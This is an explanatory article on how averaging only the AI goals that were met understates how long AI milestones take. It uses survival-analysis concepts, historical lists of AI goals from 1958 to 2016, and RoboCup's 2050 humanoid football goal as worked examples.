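# Unmet and abandoned AI goals in estimates of how long AI milestones take

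## Why averages of met goals understate how long AI goals take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do, though definitions vary. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's study of how long AGI might take, defines it as programs that match any person at virtually every cognitive task and cost no more than the person would. Researchers have worked towards something like AGI since a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, the usual starting date for the field, and forecasters have long tried to predict when they will succeed.

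One way to estimate how long an AI goal will take is to ask experts. The most important weakness of expert surveys is that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The review also cites an analysis of a limited set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction.

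Another way to estimate how long a project will take is to look at how long similar projects took in the past, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view. Someone taking the inside view instead estimates the time for each step of the current project and adds it up. The set of similar past cases is called the reference class, and how often or how fast something happened within it is the base rate.

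*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams at the same stage. He said that about 40 percent had given up, and that he could not recall any of the others finishing in under seven years or taking more than ten. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

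In the expert's answer, "seven to ten years" describes only the teams that finished. A planner who remembered that figure and forgot the 40 percent would have known roughly how long success takes, but not how likely it was.

The past cases used to forecast AI are goals. A goal is a stated AI capability that someone set out to reach, such as a program that beats the world chess champion, with the date they posed it. Its waiting time is the number of years from that date until someone meets it. The obvious procedure is to list well-known goals, look up the dates and average the waiting times. This gives a met-only average, which is a mean or median waiting time computed from met goals alone, because a goal that nobody has met has no second date and is left out.

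This is a case of survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that came through a selection and ignoring those that did not. It also appears in less formal arguments. One online essay on AI forecasting recalls that a *New York Times* editorial of October 1903 gave flying machines one to ten million years, 69 days before the Wright brothers flew, and that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before Enrico Fermi ran a controlled chain reaction. The essayist concedes that the examples are cherry-picked and that there are thousands of failed moonshots for every success like the Wright brothers'. Both intervals also start at a sceptic's remark, which in the case of flight came long after people had begun trying. The essayist sensibly proposes starting from the base rate of breakthroughs within AI, but knows of no such base rate. One computed only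 from successes would make breakthroughs look too fast, and the size of that error can be calculated.

### A hundred goals, thirty years on

Suppose that researchers posed a hundred AI goals thirty years ago, and that each goal still open has the same 2 percent chance of being met every year. This chance is the rate, or hazard. Because the rate is constant, waiting times follow an exponential distribution. The share of goals still open after *t* years is e^(−0.02*t*), and the mean wait is 1/0.02, or 50 years.

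After thirty years the share still open is e^(−0.6), which is 0.549. So about 55 goals are open and 45 are met. To find the mean wait of the 45, call it *m*, start with the open ones. Because the rate is constant, an open goal is no nearer to success than it was on its first day, and it has another 50 years to go on average. Its expected total wait is therefore 30 + 50 = 80 years. The mean over all hundred goals has to come out at 50, so

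50 = 0.451 × *m* + 0.549 × 80

which rearranges to

*m* = 50 − 30 × 0.549/0.451 = 50 − 36.5 = 13.5 years.

Averaging only the met goals gives 13.5 years, when the true average is 50. The median of the met goals is also too low, at 12.8 years, while the true median is 34.7.

The number 13.5 also depends very little on how hard the goals are. Here is the same calculation for goals of different difficulty, always thirty years after someone posed them.

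| True mean wait (years) | Goals met, of 100 | Met-only average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 70 | 12.1 |
| 50 | 45 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 26 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 14.9 |

In a met-only average, goals that take a thousand years on average look only slightly harder than goals that take 25. With a constant rate of success, that average can never exceed 15 years over a thirty-year record, because rare successes fall more or less evenly across the thirty years. For hard goals, then, the average mostly reflects the length of the record. The number of goals met, shown in the middle column, is what indicates difficulty, and the met-only average leaves it out.

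Real goals differ in difficulty, which makes the understatement worse. Suppose half of the hundred goals have a mean wait of 10 years and half a mean wait of 90, so that the overall mean is still 50. After thirty years people will have met about 62 of them, mostly the easy ones, after an average wait of 9.7 years.

### The argument in steps

The general argument does not need the 2 percent, or any particular rate:

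1. Some of the goals that people posed in the past are still open, and each of them has already waited as long as the time since someone posed it.
2. A met-only average leaves these goals out.
3. They are the goals with the longest waits, so the average of the remainder is lower than the average of all.
4. A forecaster who takes the lower average as typical will think that AI problems are more tractable than they are, and will expect AGI too soon.

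If researchers posed all the goals at the same time, the first three steps follow almost entirely from logic. Every open goal has been open for thirty years and every met goal took less time, so the open ones must raise the mean whenever they end. A rise or fall in the rate over the period would change the size of the error but not its direction.

An analysis of goals with different starting dates must also assume that waits do not depend on when the goal was posed. Statisticians have met this problem in epidemics. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) considers a sample of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and had died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that sample only if they died in under 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in under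 five. Short times are therefore overrepresented, especially among the most recent cases. In the same way, a goal from 2021 can be on a list of met goals compiled in 2026 only if somebody met it within about five years. The distortion is greater when the number of new cases is growing, because a larger share of cases are recent, as *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains for patients early in an outbreak. The same applies to a field in which people set more goals every year.

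The fourth step is easier to dispute. It assumes that the forecaster wants the typical wait for a goal of this kind, and that AGI belongs with the whole list. A shorter wait might be right if someone had independent reason to think that AGI resembles the met goals more than the open ones. That reason would have to come from the inside view rather than the list of successes, because in the thought experiment the 45 met goals were met by luck and were no easier than the other 55.

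### What a list of successes leaves unknown

Statisticians distinguish censoring from right truncation, which are easy to confuse. An open goal that appears on the list is censored, meaning that its waiting time is known only to exceed some number of years, such as thirty. When open goals are missing from the list altogether, as they are from a list of only met goals, the data are right-truncated.

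The difference matters because only censored data include the number of unmet goals. Seaman and colleagues show that a truncated sample gives no indication of what share of all waits were too long to enter it. If researchers posed a hundred AI goals, each with a 2 percent chance of being met each year, we would expect about 45 waits of under thirty years. The same 45 waits could also come from 45 goals that were all met, or from a thousand goals of which 955 never will be. One can fit a curve to the 45 waits and estimate the share of longer ones, but Seaman and colleagues warn that the estimate then depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and a good fit within the thirty years is no evidence about what happens after them.

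Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated a thousand patients, about 31 percent of them censored. The true median time to the event was 25. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method that uses finished and unfinished cases together, gave 25.09. Throwing out the censored patients gave 22.06, an error of 12 percent. This error is much smaller than the one in the hundred-goal example because fewer cases were unfinished and because the simulated rate rose with time, which made very long waits rare. For AI goals, the size of the error will likewise depend on how many are open and on whether the remaining ones are getting easier.

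Alligon and colleagues also warn against counting the time so far on an unfinished goal as its full wait. In the hundred-goal example, this means counting each open goal as 30 years. The mean rises from 13.5 to 22.6 years, which is still less than half the true mean of 50.

### When a met-only average is fair

If people eventually meet every goal and the historian waits until they have, the average of met goals is the average of all goals. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* similarly notes that durations are easy to measure if one can follow each patient indefinitely. A real record comes closer to this the longer it is compared with the waits. In the hundred-goal example, the average of met goals is 4.8 years if the historian looks after 10 years, 13.5 after 30, 24.1 after 60, and 34.3 after 100, when 86 goals have been met. Even after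 200 years, when only two goals remain open, it is 46.3. AI is about 70 years old and people posed most of its goals well after the start, so its record is short by this standard unless people meet the goals quickly.

An average of met goals correctly measures how long goals took among those that people met within thirty years. That can be worth knowing, but it doesn't help in judging whether a goal that is open today will be met within thirty years.

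### Dropped goals and forgotten goals

Adding the open goals back does not complete the record. Two other groups go missing, for different reasons.

Goals that people dropped before meeting them belong in the estimate, because they are the equivalent of the 40 percent of curriculum teams that gave up. How to enter them is less clear. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial on cancer studies, gives three ways in which a patient's time becomes censored: the event has not happened by the close of the study, the patient is lost to follow-up, or a different event makes further follow-up impossible. Dropping a goal looks like the third. Yet Alligon and colleagues object to treating an event that rules out the outcome as ordinary censoring. They cite a study of stem-cell transplants in which treating deaths this way put the five-year probability of relapse at 0.515, when the correct figure was 0.316.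 A dropped AI goal falls between ordinary censoring and a death that rules out relapse, because another group can take up the goal decades later and succeed.

Historians can't classify goals that have been forgotten. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, recommend building a reference class from unsuccessful as well as successful projects, because the projects people recall easily are typically the successful ones. Davidson acknowledges a similar selection bias in the list of eleven ambitious technologies, all of which succeeded, used in Coefficient Giving's full report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*.

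Suppose that the historian of the hundred goals now includes open ones, and finds all 45 successes but only 35 of the 55 failures, because nobody remembers the other 20. The success rate over thirty years would appear to be 45 out of 80, or 56 percent, when it was really 45 percent. Assuming a constant rate, the historian would infer a mean wait of about 36 years, which is much closer to the true 50 than the earlier estimate of 13.5 but still too short. (Goals so easy that someone met them before anyone wrote them down would push the estimate the other way.) Statistical methods can allow for unfinished goals on the list, but they cannot count goals missing from it. The historian has to find those in the documents in which people first set them, such as old research proposals and published lists of open problems.

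## Choosing the goals before knowing how they turned out

A list of past AI goals drawn up from memory in 2026 would be mostly successes, such as chess, Go and conversation. A better source is a list that somebody published before anyone knew the outcomes, because its author had no way to favour the goals that people would later meet. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find such a list and note when its author published it.
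2. Take every entry that names an AI capability. Decide what counts as one before looking up what happened.
3. Copy the wording from the original document and write down a test of success.
4. Grade each entry as met, open or unclear. An entry is unclear when its wording does not settle whether anyone has met it, or leaves the date uncertain by more than a decade or so.

The choice of which lists to study can reintroduce survivorship bias. People still quote some old forecasts because they failed badly and others because they came true, so a collection of famous lists is already selected by outcome. A rule that ignores fame is safer, such as "every list of goals in a presidential address to this society". Even then, the lists will come from a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser (2016) looked at a collection of individual AI predictions and found that about 70 percent came from the earliest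 AI scientists, a close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

The original wording matters because later quotations can be incomplete or wrong. Writers often cite the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. As Muehlhauser points out, Simon also expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quotes Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A list of AI goals that included this promise might therefore count one that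 Minsky never set.

### Four lists from 1958 to 1999

The grades that follow are one rough reading as of October 2026, and a stricter or kinder judge would move some of them.

In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell in 1958, Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The second step excludes this last forecast because it is about psychologists, not about what a machine can do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after the talk.

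It is unclear whether and when computers met Simon's theorem and music goals. Gray (1999) noted in *What Next?* that computers had solved a few open problems in mathematics, and AI systems have since proved much harder results. But Simon gave no test of importance, and "discover" may not cover a theorem that a person had already conjectured. A lenient judge would date the theorem to the 1990s and a strict one to the 2020s. The answer for music depends on which critics one asks.

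A few years after the Dartmouth conference, Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher known for a draughts program that learned from experience, published some twenty forecasts for 1984. In 1981 he graded them himself. He thought he had been right about computers taking over business paperwork, and largely right about their size and speed. Ten of the forecasts named AI capabilities, and he did not claim that any of them had been achieved.

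Six of the ten forecasts have since come true. Computers had beaten the champions at draughts and chess by the end of the 1990s and at Go by 2017. Automatic telephone translation is in use. People can tell a computer what they want done and it will ask about unclear details, which Samuel expected to replace programming. They can also talk to it about as naturally as to a human assistant. It is unclear whether three others have come true: machine learning in the operating system of every computer, teaching machines that change their methods with experience, and detective stories "by the million". One still looks unmet, because computers have not largely taken over composing popular music.

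Samuel remarked in 1981 that he would probably have made the same forecasts for the year 2000, and that many might come true by then. By 2000, only his forecasts about draughts and chess clearly had. He also maintained that steady funding from the early 1950s would have produced the speech recognition he had forecast. He may have been right, but goals missed for lack of money should still be graded as unmet, because future goals may also be underfunded.

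Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, set six grand challenges in his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. They were a world champion chess machine, a major mathematical discovery by computer, a telephone that translates, a car that avoids accidents, a system that learns from books and a system that replicates itself. The chess machine and the translating telephone now exist. The system that learns from books does too, if the test is the one Gray attributes to Reddy, reading a textbook and answering the questions at the end as well as a good college student. Whether a computer has made a major mathematical discovery is unclear for the same reason as with Simon's theorem. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but whether they count as avoiding accidents depends on the accident rate one requires. The self-replicating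 system seems to be unmet.

Gray's own list, from his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, has twelve entries and the best tests of the four. He required a good goal to be understandable, challenging, useful, testable and divisible into smaller steps. Six of his goals concern matters such as storage, security and reliability. The other six name AI capabilities:

- win Turing's imitation game at least 30 percent of the time;
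- hear as well as a native speaker;
- speak as well as a native speaker;
- see as well as a person;
- answer questions about a body of text as precisely and quickly as a human expert, and do the same for music, images, art and cinema;
- take over from a programming staff, with better results in no more time.

Gray thought that five of the twelve goals needed machine intelligence, which shows why the rule for what to include has to come first. The imitation game and the two speech goals now count as met. In five-minute conversations, people take large language models for human far more often than 30 percent of the time. Gray had expected success within fifty years, and it took about half that. It is unclear whether the goals for sight and for answering questions have been met. AI systems answer questions about text very well, but it is less certain that they do so for cinema. The programming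 goal seems unmet, since AI systems write a great deal of code but programmers direct them.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

The longest list comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. The survey asked when each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

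That definition is reasonable for a forecast but makes grading difficult, because a milestone can be feasible without anyone having achieved it. For example, the respondents expected a program to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within about three years, sooner than any other milestone on the list, but six years later none had. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, note that academic labs with little computing power have won the Angry Birds competition in most years, so the milestone may have been feasible all along without any large lab trying to reach it. The competition's organisers suspected that it was not feasible.

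In their own 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public. They kept 18 of the original 32 milestones and changed several of those. The high-school history essay became a ten-page college essay. A song "good enough to reach" the US Top 40 became a song that reaches it. The robot that assembles any LEGO set had to use non-specialised hardware in 2016 but could use specialised hardware in 2019. The changed milestones kept their names, but they are new goals, and each needs its own starting date.

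Two published gradings of the 2016 list differ. Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones as met by 1 January 2022. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, beat top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The essayist Scott Alexander graded the list in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and marked 11 milestones as met in his first table. He marked nine in two later tables, which show transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as still open.

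Alexander counts poker but not Atari. The 2016 wording requires a win on all Atari games, but DeepMind tested Agent57 on a standard set of 57. Alexander also dates three milestones to 2021 that Zhang and colleagues did not count: sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes, writing simple Python programs, and reconstructing a scene from video. So for the same list at the same date, Zhang and colleagues count two successes and Alexander counts four, with only poker in common.

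Asking experts does not settle such disagreements. In 2022 Katja Grace, who led the first survey, asked a new panel about the same 32 milestones, including those already met. Alexander found that the panel expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked about all 32 again, whether or not the researchers judged them achieved, and added seven more. Keeping achieved milestones is the right practice, because removing them would make the list harder every year. But the forecasts cannot replace a judgment of which milestones have been met.

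A rough update to October 2026 keeps Alexander's 11 and adds two. One is translation at the level of a fluent amateur. The other is the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, on which AI systems now outscore the best human entrants. In 12 more cases systems come close, but nobody has settled the stated comparison:

- language and mathematics: deciphering a language from a single parallel text, phone banking, reading aloud like a voice actor, and routine research mathematics;
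- seeing and learning: recognising an object after one picture, winning at every Atari game, learning a random game in ten minutes, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world;
- physical tasks: folding laundry, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres;
- music: a Top 40 song, and a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's.

Seven of the goals still appear to be unmet: learning to translate speech from subtitled films, mastering Go with no more practice than a human professional, beating the best players at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, beating novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes of play, assembling any LEGO set, and writing a bestselling novel. Some of these were nearly met. For example, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15 percent of players on the European StarCraft server but did not beat the very best.

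Grace and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2016, so its ten-year forecasts have just come due. Respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being met within ten years. On the rough grading, ten of those 20 are met, five are unclear and five are open. Three of the other 12 are also met, including the Putnam competition, which respondents had placed 34 years away.

| List | Entries | AI capabilities | Met | Unclear | Open |
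|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Samuel, for 1984 | about 20 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Reddy, 1988 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gray, 1999 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 32 | 32 | 13 | 12 | 7 |

Some of the 57 AI capabilities in the table are repeats. Chess is on three of the lists, and so is some form of mathematical discovery. Anyone who pools the lists has to merge such entries and choose a starting date, which can change the result a great deal. Chess took forty years counting from Simon's talk, but nine counting from Reddy's address. The pooled sample is also small and uneven. The worked example later on uses even fewer goals, ten, so it can only illustrate the arithmetic.

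### Counting successes against forecasts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the number of milestones met by the start of 2022 fitted the respondents' forecasts. For each milestone, they combined the individual answers into a single curve giving the probability of success by any date, and read off the probability for 1 January 2022. If these probabilities were 50, 20 and 10 percent for three milestones, the expected number of successes would be 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

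They ran a simulation to see how far the actual number might differ from the expected one. Each of the 10,000 runs randomly drew success or failure for every milestone according to its probability, then counted the successes. For the 2016 survey, the average count was 3.92, and 95 percent of the counts fell between 1 and 7. The real count was two. For the 2019 survey, the average was 1.65, the corresponding range was 0 to 4, and the real count was one.

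Both real counts were lower than forecast but well within the range of chance, so the researchers concluded that the numbers did not differ significantly. This is weak support for the forecasts, because with only about four successes expected, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two and still pass. For 2016 the researchers report a p-value of 0.95, the share of simulated counts at least as high as the real one. Their two-sided test gives the same figure because a count can't be negative, so their formula tests only for too many successes. Evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic would be at the low end, where fewer than 5 percent of the simulated counts were below two.

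Who grades the milestones matters more here than the statistics. By Alexander's dates, four milestones had been met by January 2022, almost exactly the number forecast. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the 2016 respondents, because they forecast when milestones would be feasible, while the count includes only those that someone had achieved and announced. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models might already have met several milestones that nobody had tested them on.

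Another problem with treating milestones as separate draws is that one system can meet several of them. Alexander reports that the survey's judges credited ChatGPT with five at once. The real number of successes will therefore vary more than in the simulation, with long gaps and sudden jumps. Those five successes are also weaker evidence for a base rate than five from separate efforts.

### The selection that remains

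Listing goals in advance removes the bias of choosing only those that were met, but the list's author still had to choose which goals to include. Four other kinds of selection remain, and they bias the average waiting time in different directions.

Authors tend to list goals they think are feasible. Zhang and colleagues say that they wanted milestones that could plausibly be resolved, and a respondent with twelve minutes for a survey has little to say about goals two centuries away. Leaving out the hardest goals lowers the average wait. In the mixed example from the previous section, fifty goals have a mean wait of 10 years and fifty have a mean wait of 90. If an author leaves out half of the hard ones, the mean over the list falls from 50 years to about 37.

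The strength of this effect depends on how well authors can tell hard goals from easy ones. The evidence suggests they cannot do this well. Alexander puts the correlation between the order in which the 2022 panel expected the milestones to be reached and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. But that figure covers a short period and a list already filtered for feasibility, so authors may still be good at excluding very remote goals.

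Hard goals are also more likely to be listed, because people leave off goals they have already met. Gray writes that most of his goals had been around for many years, openly or implicitly, and he had no reason to list any that people had met by 1999. Leaving those out raises the average wait. In the hundred-goal example, someone who listed only the 55 goals still open in year thirty, and counted from the day somebody first posed them, would get a mean wait of 80 years instead of 50.

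Counting each goal's wait from the date of the list solves this if all the goals are equally hard, but not if their difficulty varies. In the mixed example, about 38 goals are still open after thirty years, and nearly all of them are hard ones. Their mean wait from then on is about 85 years. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, reports biases in a list of mathematical conjectures.

Easy goals often leave no record because someone meets them before anyone writes them down. Researchers who build a new language model find that it can do many things nobody had set out to achieve, and those capabilities have no starting date from which to measure how long they took. Leaving out such goals also raises the average. If twenty of the fifty easy goals in the mixed example go unrecorded, the mean over the remaining eighty goals rises from 50 years to 60 or more. A later search cannot fully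 correct this, because an easy success may never have appeared in any document.

Benchmarks introduce a different distortion. A test is useless to its designers if every system passes it or every system scores zero, so they aim just beyond what current systems can do. Several of the 2016 milestones come with a note on the state of the art. For the twenty-minute Atari milestone, Grace and colleagues mention that the best-known system beat professional testers on 47 percent of games after hundreds of hours of play. The milestone requires beating novices on 50 percent of games after twenty minutes.

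The average wait rises if a benchmark designer leaves out goals that are met quickly, and falls if the designer leaves out goals that take very long. The second effect is normally larger, because a few very long waits raise a mean a lot. If three goals take 1, 10 and 100 years, their mean wait is 37 years, but a designer who keeps only the middle one gets 10. A list of benchmarks will therefore tend to make AI goals look quicker to reach and more alike in difficulty than they are.

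Nobody can add up these four effects, because their sizes are unknown and vary from list to list. One partial check is to compare enthusiasts' lists with sceptics' lists. Enthusiasts list what machines will soon do. Sceptics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Muehlhauser judges the most substantive critic of early AI, concentrate on what machines can't do, so their lists are likely to lean towards hard goals. If the two kinds of list gave similar waiting times, their authors' opinions about feasibility would matter little. If the sceptics' goals took much longer, the figure for AI goals in general would probably lie between the two.

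## Recording goals that are still open: robot football and household robots

An open goal needs a fuller entry than a met one, because it has no date of success to close the matter. Someone who reads the entry years later has to be able to work out how long people had been waiting, and what exactly they were waiting for. Five items cover this:

1. the date on which someone posed the goal, and the document in which they did so;
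2. the exact wording;
3. the deadline, if the author set one;
4. the last date on which someone checked that the goal was still open;
5. the test that would settle whether anyone has met it.

The recorded wait for an open goal runs only to the date someone last checked it. If a historian finds in 2020 that nobody has met a goal from 1990, and does the calculations in 2026, the historian knows only that the wait is longer than 30 years. Writing "36 years" assumes that nobody succeeded after the 2020 check, and if that is wrong, AI goals will look slower to reach than they are. The assumption is safe for a famous goal, because a success would be in the news, but not for an obscure one.

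The best time to write the test is while the goal is still far off. Once a system comes close, its builders have a reason to read the wording loosely, and their critics have a reason to read it strictly.

### The wording of RoboCup's goal

Researchers founded RoboCup, a yearly robotics competition, in the 1990s to build a robot team that could beat the human world champions at football. In *RoboCup*, a paper from the time of the first contest in Nagoya in 1997, Kitano, Asada and colleagues wrote that the ultimate goal was to beat Brazil's World Cup team. They expected this to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries". They wanted robots that could run, kick and head the ball like people, but thought a humanoid team was impossible with the technology of the day.

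According to RoboCup's *Objective*, the official goal is now for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to win a game under FIFA's official rules against the winner of the most recent World Cup, by the middle of the 21st century. Most people shorten the deadline to "by 2050". This differs somewhat from the older goal of beating Brazil, since robots might beat Brazil in a year when another country holds the title. An entry should quote the official wording and mention the older version.

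The robot football goal could be dated to 1993, 1997 or 1998, which gives a wait of 33, 29 or 28 years as of 2026. According to RoboCup's own history, the group behind it decided in June 1993 to launch a robot football contest, first called the Robot J-League. The first contest took place in 1997, and *RoboCup humanoid challenge* (Kitano and Asada, 1998) was a paper devoted to the humanoid version. The usual choice is 1997, which is reasonable because the 1993 plan to hold a contest did not yet include the goal of beating the world champions.

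RoboCup defends its fifty-year horizon with two precedents: the progress from the Wright brothers' aircraft to the Apollo Moon landing, and from the first digital computers to Deep Blue's victory at chess. People met both goals, so this is an average of two cases that excludes unmet goals. One of the intervals is also wrong, since 66 years passed between the first flight in 1903 and the Moon landing in 1969. The deadline reflects the founders' ambition and is very weak evidence of how long such a project takes.

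### From a penalty kick to eleven a side

The first humanoid contest took place in Fukuoka in 2002. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes a penalty in which a robot called Foot-Prints approached the ball "step by agonizingly slow step" and nudged it past a wobbling goalkeeper.

Since then the organisers have changed the rules every year to bring them closer to FIFA's. *The RoboCup Humanoid League on the Road to 2050* (Paetzel and Hofer, 2019) reports that by 2019 the rules allowed two adult-sized robots per team on a field twice the previous size, and that smaller robots had scored under natural light for the first time. Adult-sized robots were still fragile, and a person had to walk behind each one to catch it when it fell, according to *The human in the loop Perspectives and challenges for RoboCup 2050* (Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 the adult-sized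 teams played three against three without these handlers, according to Alessandra Rossi, a RoboCup trustee, interviewed in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026). That year she also played on a human team that beat the winning robots, though she found the robots surprisingly fast.

On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, the German robot football team B-Human, from Bremen, beat another German team, HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls the game the first full eleven-a-side match between humanoid robots.

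Other accounts describe a smaller match. It lasted one half and took place after the official competition, according to *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (Batelka, 2026), a University of Bremen press release. Ten robots played against nine, according to *［ロボカップ世界大会2026］ヒューマノイドとフィジカルAIが変える競技…現地レポート前編* (中川, 2026), an on-site report by the roboticist Yukiko Nakagawa. RoboCup also describes the teams as "full-sized", but B-Human plays in a division for robots under 125 centimetres tall and 25 kilograms in weight (RoboCup, *Humanoid Soccer League*, 2026).

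B-Human's own paper describes the match more modestly than the organisers' announcement does. In *B-Human '26*, Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) call it a demonstration match and name handling flying balls as the most important work still to do. The table compares the match with what the goal requires.

| | The goal | Incheon, 5 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | the World Cup winners | another robot team |
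| Players | 11 against 11 | 10 against 9 |
| Length | 90 minutes | one half |
| Pitch | about 105 by 68 metres | 22 by 14 metres |
| Speed | sprints of over 30 km/h | walking at up to 7 km/h |
| Ball | on the ground and in the air | on the ground |

A full-sized pitch has about 23 times the area of the one in Incheon. The robots also coordinate over a wireless network. The league's rules let each team send up to 12,000 messages per match, which no human team could do.

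The robots have come closest to the goal in autonomy. UT Austin (2026) reports that its robots played games entirely on their own, finding the ball and adapting to opponents. Saklani (2026), in *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds*, notes that people still relay the referee's commands to the robots.

Observers disagree about what is holding the robots back. In a survey of RoboCup participants that Rossi and colleagues cite, respondents rated locomotion both the most important and the most difficult research area for 2050. The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they're coming for the human World Cup* (2026) argues that the body is no longer the hard part. Its evidence is that 38 of the 59 humanoid teams now buy their robots from one company, Booster Robotics, and spend their effort on software. It also mentions that humanoid robots have beaten a human half-marathon record.

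But running a long way in a roughly straight line is not much like playing football. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls even the most basic football skills "a substantial challenge" for humanoids, because the robot has to see a moving ball and adjust its body to it at the same time. B-Human's robots have since done this well enough to win every game they played in their division, but their opponents were also walking robots. The Next Web, though enthusiastic, describes the gap to human players as huge.

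### Why the entry is "more than 29 years"

RoboCup's goal is neither met nor failed. In a list of AI goals it is censored at 29 years.

If robots beat the world champions on schedule in 2050, the goal will have taken 53 years to meet. The 2026 entry would be the same whether they succeed in 2030, in 2050 or never. Calling the goal a failure would be premature, because nobody knows yet whether it will be met. Leaving it out would repeat the mistake of averaging only the goals that were met.

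The entry contributes 29 years of exposure without a success, which is evidence against a high rate of success but weak evidence about anything else. If a goal is met at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that it is still open after 29 years is e^(−2.9), or about 6 percent. At 5 percent a year the chance is 23 percent, at 2 percent a year 56 percent, and at 1 percent a year 75 percent. So one goal open this long makes a rate of 10 percent a year look unlikely but barely helps distinguish 2 percent from 1 percent. A later section combines entries like this one in a Kaplan-Meier estimate.

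The deadline needs its own line in the entry because the goal can remain open after it passes. If no robot team has won by the end of 2050, the founders' forecast will have been wrong, but the entry will still show an open goal with a wait of more than 53 years. A historian who had recorded Arthur Samuel's draughts and chess goals as failures when his forecasts' deadline passed in 1984 would have been wrong, because both were met later.

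### Why partial progress does not count

RoboCup announced the Incheon match as a major milestone, "more than halfway on the path to the 2050 goal". Of the 53 years allowed for the goal, 29 have passed, but nobody knows whether more than half of the work is done. It took 24 years to get from a penalty kick in Fukuoka to a match of ten robots against nine, and there is no reason to expect the remaining problems to take a similar time.

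Giving the goal partial credit would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether to count it as a quarter of a success or a tenth. It would also be unfair to other entries. Computers were beating amateurs at chess by the late 1960s, but Herbert Simon's chess goal counts as met in 1997 because he had asked for a world champion. If beating amateurs had counted, the wait for chess would have been about ten years instead of forty.

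A milestone can have its own entry if somebody posed it in advance. Kitano and colleagues' first subgoal, for robots to play "reasonably well with modified rules", qualifies. The 2026 teams probably do, but "reasonably well" doesn't specify a test, so this entry would have to be graded unclear. Adding "eleven humanoids a side" to the list in July 2026, because two teams had just managed something like it, would be choosing a goal by its outcome. It would also let one project dominate the record. If a historian split RoboCup into four goals and three were met, the project would have a 75 percent success rate while its actual aim remained unmet.

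This method throws away information about partial progress. Robots that play eleven a side are surely nearer to beating the world champions than robots that take a minute over a penalty. Anyone forecasting robot football in particular should use that information as part of the inside view, but a base rate is only usable if every goal in the list is counted in the same way.

### Writing the test for 2050

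Rossi and colleagues show that a match alone may not settle whether RoboCup's goal has been met. FIFA's rules don't limit a player's size or shape, so a team could field a goalkeeper as large as the goal, or a striker that fires the ball from a cannon, and nobody would be impressed if it won. The goal's official wording rules out the worst cases by requiring humanoid robots, but a humanoid could still be twice as fast as any person.

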